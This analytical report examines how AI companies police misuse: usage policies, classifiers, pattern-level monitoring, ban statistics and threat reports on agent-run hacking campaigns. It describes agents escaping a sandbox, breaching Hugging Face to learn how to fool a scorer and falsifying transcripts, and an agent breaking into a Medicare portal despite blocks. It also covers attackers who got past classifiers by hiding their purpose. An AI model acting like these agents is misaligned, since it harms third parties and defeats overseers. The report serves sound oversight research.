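OpenAI at first vetted applications before they went live. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that developers could stop waiting for approval in October 2022 and stop registering their applications in November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. From then on OpenAI relied on monitoring. The system that Anthropic and OpenAI now use for chat works roughly like this:

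1. The company publishes a policy that applies to everyone who uses its models.
2. Classifiers read prompts and answers and flag likely violations. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of harm, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).
3. Staff may review what the classifiers flag, along with complaints from users.
4. The company warns the user, or limits or closes the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity and past violations among the things it considers. The user can appeal.

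Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company uses investigators' findings to improve its classifiers and policies, which is iterative deployment on a small scale.

Classifiers are useful only where a company has turned them on. Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but did not run them on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. In the meantime, about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Agents make gaps like this more likely because they reach customers through coding tools, browser extensions and other companies' software, and classifiers need to cover all of these.

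### Four hundred harmless clicks

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic give an example of harm that a check on single messages will miss. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertising systems.

Suppose a man earns money whenever someone clicks an advert on his website. He has an agent open a page, click the advert and go on to the next page, 400 times. A classifier rates each step for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI company flags anything above 0.5. Every step scores 0.02, because clicking is ordinary behaviour, so the company calculates that 0% of his 400 requests broke the rules. If he repeats the job every hour for a day, the agent clicks 9,600 times and the result is still 0%. Only someone who looks at the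 clicks together can see that something is wrong.

Someone who wants to commit click fraud but has only a chat assistant might ask it how the fraud works, and a classifier could recognise the question. They would then have to do the clicking themselves or find somebody else to do it. With an agent, they can have the clicking done without mentioning fraud.

The company may not deal with the man directly either. Perhaps a marketing firm built the agent and sells it to website owners, so the requests come from the firm's software through its account. If Anthropic closes that account, it cuts off the firm's honest customers too, but leaving it open means the fraud can continue.

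Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats both the firm and the website owner as users, and makes users responsible for what their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". The policy also forbids services that disguise which software is sending the requests. OpenAI has a related rule that anyone who runs a platform giving other people direct access to its models must first get OpenAI's approval.

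Holding users responsible works less well when an agent does more than the user asked. If a user asks about one patient and the agent opens every patient's file, the user may have broken the rules without meaning to. The threat of a ban gives users a reason to supervise their agents, but banning this user would not stop the model from doing the same for another user.

### What the rules added about agents

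Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, mentioned agents only once, in a rule requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI system, whether a chatbot or an agent. Anthropic released computer use a few months later, and then its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited both products when it announced a new section, effective that September, on breaking into computers and networks. The 2024 policy already forbade unauthorised access to computer systems, and the new section mostly made that prohibition more specific. Anthropic also published a guide for people who use agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. The March 2026 version rules out click farming, spamming crisis helplines and using someone's stored credentials to change their account without authorisation.

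Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. It includes rules for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Any limits on its speed or force must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model.

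OpenAI has made similar changes. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it issued *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which told users not to automate stock trades, or to automate decisions about matters such as credit and employment without human involvement. That October, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review before anyone automated "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas. The version in force since 20 November 2026 replaces "decisions" with "actions", and explains that these include transactions and submissions. This matters because an agent that submits a person's insurance claim may not decide anything, but a mistake in the form could still cost that person the payment.

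The new rules are harder to enforce than to write. For example, a classifier can check the requests a customer's robot arm sends to Claude, but it can't detect whether someone is standing next to the arm with a stop button.

### Reading the whole pattern

Anthropic changed its monitoring more than its rules. When it launched computer use in October 2024, it still had classifiers for abuses it expected, such as creating social media accounts. Sumers and colleagues built a second system for abuses that the company had not predicted or that would show up only across many requests.

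A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened as a result. The original interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots. Because the summaries are short, a model can read hundreds of them together. It then writes a report on the overall pattern, usually across one user's interactions, in which it assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. If the level is high enough, a person reads the report, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and decides whether to warn or ban the user.

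In the click-farm case, the first stage would produce 400 unremarkable summaries. The second would produce a report showing that one user's agent had clicked on 400 adverts and done nothing else, and a reviewer could then ask why.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a model writing a report from 300 summaries would be using about 12 inaccurate ones, so reviewers need to check the originals.

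The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the description of harms it worked from did not cover. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst abuse it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is encouraging, but the study dates from February 2025, when computer use was new. Sumers and colleagues also measured how often the system's harm ratings agreed with those of human reviewers, but did not publish the results.

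OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model also examines steps together, though mainly to catch the model's own misconduct. Monitoring carried over at both companies, but judging each message by itself was not enough.

### False alarms, privacy and delay

Any monitor that looks for rare abuse among many honest users will raise a lot of false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is abusive, and a monitor catches 95% of abusive users but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million users, it flags 950 abusive ones and 9,990 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Reviewing whole patterns gives the monitor more evidence, which should reduce false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. A professional tester may also click on the same advert 400 times. This is legitimate if the website owner and the advertiser agreed to the test, but the record of clicks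 may not show that they did.

Anthropic's current policy lets it act when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2024 policy referred to learning that one had occurred. Suspicion is a more realistic standard when the evidence is a pattern, but it makes wrongful bans more likely.

False alarms can also interrupt work that the user isn't watching. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A person who is chatting might notice a worse answer, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight might not find out until morning, if at all.

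Monitoring intrudes more on privacy the more content it has to cover. A classifier scores each message, and staff need to look only at those with high scores. To judge a pattern, a company also has to summarise ordinary activity, and reviewers may read a random sample of a suspect's unflagged requests. An agent's requests can contain screenshots, emails and files about people who never agreed to Anthropic's terms, such as patients in a drug trial. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as strictly as access to the originals. Users cannot avoid this kind of review just by opting out of training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the company may still process some content from people who opt out.

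Delay may be the most serious drawback, because nobody can recognise a pattern of 400 clicks after the first one. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the same limitation in AI companies' monitoring of their own agents, since reviewers see actions only after the agents have taken them. Bans on chat users also come late, but a harmful answer usually does no damage until a person acts on it. By the time a company bans the owner of a click farm, the advertisers have already paid. Companies therefore still need checks that can block a single dangerous action immediately.

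### What the ban figures count

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's latest enforcement figures, which cover January to June 2026. The table also includes figures from the January 2026 and August 2025 editions, and from an earlier version of the page, *Platform Security* (2025). We calculated the last column.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
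|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but the figures do not show whether abuse by agents caused the increase. They do not separate agents from chat, or fraudsters from people who signed up in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic may ban accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. The two earliest editions mentioned only the usage policy, so the older and newer figures may not count the same things. The figures also count accounts, not people, so someone who opens several accounts may be counted more than once.

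Successful appeals rose faster than bans, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or became more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal.

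OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for banned accounts or appeals. OpenAI also publishes data on its services in the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that this data counts actions, so a single piece of content may count more than once, and that suspensions include warnings. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many users lost access.

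These numbers don't show whether enforcement still prevents harm when the user delegates to an agent. To judge that, we would need to know how many bans involved agents, how much damage those agents did before the bans, and how much abuse the monitoring missed. A company could publish the first figure fairly easily.

### Models that run without a provider

All of this depends on a company that handles the requests. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own machine has no such company to monitor them or close their account. Mistral publishes some of its models this way. Under its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*, it may suspend violators or report them to the authorities. Suspension affects people who use Mistral through an account, which somebody running a downloaded copy doesn't need. Mistral could report such a person only if it found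 out some other way what they were doing.

Developers of open-weight models have to rely mostly on what they do before publication. Reflection trained its Beam model to refuse harmful requests and tested it as an agent. Some developers also publish classifiers that others can run, such as Meta's Llama Guard. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers may well use one and ban people who break its rules, but a fraudster running the model at home has no reason to. Sumers and colleagues point out that some classifiers, including Llama Guard, judge one interaction at a time, so Llama Guard would probably miss the click farm even if someone ran it.

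Training has an advantage over enforcement for open-weight agents, because a model's refusals remain in every downloaded copy until someone retrains that copy to remove them.

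## Threat reports: malicious use from chat assistance to automated campaigns

Ban totals show how many accounts a company closed, but not what the account holders were doing. Threat-intelligence reports describe their activity in a small number of cases. OpenAI began publishing these reports when its models mostly wrote text, and both OpenAI and Anthropic still publish them now that criminals and spies use agents.

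### From writing messages to breaking in

OpenAI started its public threat reports in February 2024. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. They also wrote that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, and did not get new ways to attack from OpenAI's models.

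OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives a typical example of an old fraud with some of the labour automated. Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to men in Indonesia. An automated chatbot greeted the men who clicked on the advert. The scammers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men for larger and larger payments, and to produce daily reports on how much they might get from each victim.

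Anthropic's cases changed faster. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that when Anthropic issued its first threat report in March 2025, malicious users were copying text out of a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages, and that after Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write their programs more quickly (CyberScoop, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and help decide how much ransom to demand. He may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some of his demands exceeded $500,000.

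Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The users ranged from suspected state spies to a single French-speaking activist, who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14.

OpenAI's statement of October 2025 and Anthropic's of September 2026 come from different companies with different products, so they can't simply be read as a before and an after. Two months before OpenAI wrote about old playbooks, Anthropic had already described an agent carrying out attacks. The companies also disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic says that the attacks of 2026 relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing, and differed in who did the work. That account may be slightly too reassuring, since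 the activist got into several websites through a flaw that nobody had documented.

### The campaign reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

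People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude Code did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The group had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude also overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, so the attackers had to check its claims.

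The 80% to 90% figure leaves out the work of building the system that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the agent. So the agent let skilled attackers do much more, but this case does not show that an unskilled person could have done the same.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations, improved its classifiers and began work on a system to detect automated attacks early. It disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November, two months after detecting it. A day later it corrected its summary, where it had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Outsiders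 could not have checked either figure, because only Anthropic has the logs.

### GTG-20006

The most extensive case in the September 2026 report concerns a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006. One operator speaks Russian, and Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group was particularly interested in military drones and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

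GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software recognised one of the group's malicious programs, agents altered the program until it escaped detection. A person still chose the targets, but otherwise mostly stepped in to improve the automated workflows. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

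Readers can easily mistake the number of targets for the number of victims. CyberScoop's article on the 2025 campaign opened by saying that hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that the group had only scouted or listed in its plans.

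### What defenders could use

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the names of their malicious files. Anyone who finds the same traces on their own network can infer that the same people attacked them. Anthropic's November 2025 report included no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that this left other organisations unable to tell whether they had been victims too.

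Others were harsher. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had failed and which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

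Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This helps a large security company protect its customers, but is little help to a chemical manufacturer that has no such agreement and wants to check its own servers.

The September 2026 report does include public indicators for GTG-20006 and many of the other cases. Anthropic also answers some of Easterly's questions in it by describing how much people directed different operations and admitting that its safeguards sometimes failed. Part of the GTG-20006 case has outside support, because Microsoft had published its own report in July 2026 on how the attackers stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi.

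Indicators may be becoming less useful. If agents can rebuild a malicious program as soon as security software recognises it, a published description of the program will soon be out of date. Anthropic itself draws this conclusion from GTG-20006. It adopted indicators, the security industry's standard way of sharing evidence, just as one of its own cases showed that attackers could evade them with less effort.

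### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether misuse is getting worse in general. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the user's techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample was not random.

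Anthropic gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and what harm resulted or could have resulted. It added these components, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply theirs. If someone uses Claude to build working malware with no known victim, and the impact component is zero, multiplying gives a total of zero, however dangerous the malware. Adding still gives a substantial score, which is useful if Anthropic hopes to catch people before they attack anyone. A high score therefore means that a case is concerning, not that the attack would have succeeded.

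The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this. It could in principle explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk users and 1,000 higher-risk users were active in each half, and that Anthropic always caught 40% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk users in the first half and 50% in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from

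200 / (200 + 400) ≈ 33% to 500 / (500 + 400) ≈ 56%

although nothing had changed among the users themselves. That would be a big improvement in detection, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the rise it accounts for. The scores also draw partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to the classifiers might have raised the scores as well.

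Guru and colleagues also point out that requests related to developing malware and other attack tools became less common, while requests suggesting that the user was already inside a network became more common. This fits their view that attackers moved from preparation to live operations, but we would also expect it if Anthropic had become better at catching people who were inside networks.

Although 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, those who used only the chat interface had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those who used only agentic coding tools. Using an agent therefore did not by itself distinguish the riskiest users, at least among the accounts that Anthropic had caught and studied closely.

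GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. Guru and colleagues think it differed from those users by having an agent chain the techniques into a whole operation. A company that only counted suspicious techniques would have rated GTG-1002 about the same as them. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect the chaining.

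### How fast the loop runs

Anthropic and OpenAI respond to misuse of agents through the same process they used for chatbots, but with new detection methods. Investigators notice suspicious activity and trace the connected accounts, the company bans those accounts, and staff use the findings to improve detection. After the extortion case of August 2025, for example, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity and shared technical indicators with partners. It has since added safeguards to its most capable models that block some cyber requests immediately.

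The loop may be too slow. The ten days in September 2025 covered only the time from detection to a full picture of the operation, and the attackers were already at work before they were detected. In cases from 2026, people connected with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude, so his requests seemed to come from honest customers.

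Influence operations give a company time to intervene that it doesn't have when an agent breaks into a network. A propagandist has to draft articles and set up fake accounts before reaching any readers, and Anthropic can see the drafting. It says it disrupted several such operations before they had built an audience.

A ban may also achieve little. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, but the operator was back within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped him from using Claude to develop the system further, but the system ran on local models and continued to work.

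Blocking requests as they arrive looks more promising. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the help the researcher got was mostly clerical. It also found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Their safeguards may have worked, but it may also be that fewer criminals could get access to these models or that Anthropic missed the ones who did.

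### What happened after the model refused

The reports also provide some evidence about refusals in real use. The first case in the table comes from OpenAI, and the others come from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| User | What the model refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | Planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister | The campaign apparently went ahead without the model |
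| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | He attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Chinese police academy student | A report for suppressing unrest | After further prompting, the model produced guidance that named ten citizens to control |
| Two Iranian security units | Openly stated profiling and propaganda | The model still helped build many of their surveillance tools |
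| Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Safeguards worked less well when he concealed the purpose |

These refusals did some good. Claude would not, for instance, help the propagandist provoke the security forces into acting against the people he named. But users often got something close to what they wanted, especially when they asked for software. A request to build a database or a browser extension may look the same whether it comes from a shop or a secret police force, so the model has little basis for refusing. Li and Zhao would predict this weakness.

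Still, the table probably makes refusals look less effective than they are. Someone who asks for malware, is refused and gives up is unlikely to appear in a threat report. Investigators write about people who persisted, and refusals worked worst against them.

### Who gets into a report

The companies choose the cases, and Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical ones. The statement that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations therefore applies to the operations in the report, and is weak evidence about misuse as a whole. An agent running a spy campaign is far more likely to be included than someone who asks a chatbot to polish a phishing email.

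The companies cannot count the misuse they miss, but outside tips are a hint that they miss more than a little. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its report through such tips. One tip came from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the other came from OpenAI. Anthropic might have found both operations eventually, but there may be others that nobody has reported.

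Threat reports will also tend to miss attackers who are careful enough to avoid the large providers, so the people the companies catch may be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that if she were a Chinese state hacker, she would build her own system rather than use Claude, where Anthropic was likely to notice her. She suspected that GTG-1002 wanted to be seen. That is speculation, but careful attackers do have an alternative. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement described operations that used locally run models, which OpenAI cannot monitor.

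The companies also find it hard to measure the damage. OpenAI's evidence that the dating scammers were making thousands of dollars a day came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it. Agents should make this easier in one respect, since the provider can see the model's commands and the data they returned. But some of the passwords that Claude told GTG-1002's operators it had obtained did not work. An investigator who trusted the agent's account of the attack would have overestimated the harm, so even with complete logs a company needs to check with the victims.

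## Incident reports: what companies disclosed when agents caused harm

Threat reports describe what customers did with a model. Post-mortems cover harm caused by the company's own system, explaining what went wrong and what the company changed. OpenAI published post-mortems about ChatGPT and continued to do so when its agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. It had much more trouble noticing those break-ins and, in one case, telling the victim than it did publishing the post-mortems.

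### Two post-mortems about ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw other people's queries and personal information. OpenAI took the service offline and four days later explained the cause, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI* (2023). A bug in an open-source library had caused the leak, which may also have exposed the payment information of about 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI apologised and said it had notified the affected users and sent the library's maintainers a patch. It also tested the fix extensively and added redundant checks, according to PhoneArena's *OpenAI admits that a bug allowed ChatGPT to leak*.

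The second post-mortem was about a model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training and more guardrails for honesty. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Willison (2025) found the first post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second because it described in detail how the company builds and tests its updates.

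OpenAI concluded that it should test for behavioural problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Marketing AI Institute adds that the company promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

In both cases users could see the fault themselves, and OpenAI could stop it within days by changing one product. The people affected were its own customers, so it knew how to reach them. The agents that caused harm in 2026 were not part of a product, and the people they harmed had not been using them.

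### Warnings from May to July

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a safety test. Before releasing a model, OpenAI measures how well the model can hack in order to choose suitable safeguards. It ran these tests in a sandbox without direct internet access, and the agents were supposed to work separately. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to training runs two months earlier.

- 12 May: An agent in training leaves a note on an internal service, asking other agents for a file it cannot reach. Others find the notes and turn the service into a message board.
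- 26 May: Agents get onto the internet without permission and use strangers' exposed credentials to post material on Hugging Face. Around this time an internal team notices an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A security monitor raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation whose agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop.
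- 4 and 5 July: The agents' activity overloads the service and it fails. Responders discover that agents have gained administrator powers over it. They take it offline and rebuild it, which also happens to erase the message board.
- 7 July: Hacking evaluations resume.
- 8 July: Agents are back on the internet and have built a new message board.

OpenAI's staff had come across the message board twice before the July outage, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. They treated the outage as a security fault, so they closed the holes they had found, told the vendor about the flaw and had the evaluations running again within two days. Mowshowitz had warned about patching visible faults without asking why the model caused them, and their response is a clear example.

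OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about how much blame its staff deserve. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have". The second wording is fairer because responders had identified the behaviour on 27 June and let it continue.

### From the break-in to the disclosure

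On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. It was also the first to tell the public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous system of agents had attacked it, but not whose model the agents were running on. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data had been affected.

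OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, this time because agents were breaking into the company's internal systems. In the roughly five and a half hours before responders began stopping the evaluation, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI (2026) announced its part in it on 21 July.

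Hugging Face's disclosure probably sped up this discovery, but OpenAI would likely have made it anyway, though still a week late, because its own alert led it to the stolen credentials. The 19 July alert came from what the agents were doing to OpenAI, so it is not evidence that OpenAI would have noticed an attack that affected only outsiders.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from elsewhere in the industry. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing to build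 defences. OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. It had published its ChatGPT post-mortems within about a week, but the agents had left far more to investigate.

Safeguards designed for chat also hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model instead. Its staff remarked that the attacker, unlike them, was bound by no usage policy. This turned out to be nearly true. The attacker was running on models from a company that has a usage policy, but such policies are written for customers, not for a company's own tests.

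### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices studying how the agents had behaved. OpenAI did not pay them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

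Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's first explanation. In July the company had described models "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A company can stop agents from stealing answers by hiding the answers better, but that will not help much if the agents want to deceive the scorer.

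Some agents still refused, calling the attack unethical and leaving the message board. But over 90% of those active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, although they realised it was out of scope. One agent hesitated because it thought the user had not authorised harm to Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first took this as authorisation. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in AISI's simulations, where it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

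The review is good evidence about the agents but poor evidence about OpenAI's management, because its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's investigation process and planned reforms. Wijk and colleagues therefore did not check why staff let the run continue in June, or whether the new rules would have stopped it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though the investigators stated that they had marked every redaction important to their conclusions.

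A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the review was also posted, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That would have let outsiders examine the decision of 27 June, the part of the story that most needs an independent account.

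### Would the product safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI writes that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The four pieces of evidence it gives vary in quality.

OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output, but the company had switched them off for the evaluation. The evaluation consisted of hacking tasks, and classifiers that block hacking should flag an agent even when it is doing what the testers asked. A safeguard for this test would have needed to distinguish the assigned exercise from the attack on Hugging Face, and the result doesn't show that the classifiers could have done that.

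In a new version of the test, agents also became much less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its products. The rate "can drop over 100x", which is more impressive, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't publish a starting rate. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might have achieved nothing, because this attack depended on many agents pooling their work. But one agent found the credentials and shared them with all the rest, so a few failures among tens of thousands of agents could still be serious.

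The third safeguard, auto-review, has another model check risky tool calls before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. In a product, it blocks a flagged action or asks the user. An evaluation has no user to ask, so auto-review would have had to block the actions itself. It would also have needed an accurate record of them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both statements may be true if they refer to different records, but outsiders can't tell.

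OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved these monitors using what it learned from this incident, so we would expect them to catch it. They could perform much worse on a new kind of misconduct.

More alerts might not have helped much. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the intrusion, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

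### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while working on an ordinary research task about public spending on medicine. Its behavior is harder to attribute to its instructions than that of the Hugging Face agents, which OpenAI had asked to hack. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, got around repeated blocks, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

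According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The non-public material it did access included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The agent overstepped without a malicious user or a planted instruction, on the kind of task that customers give agents every day.

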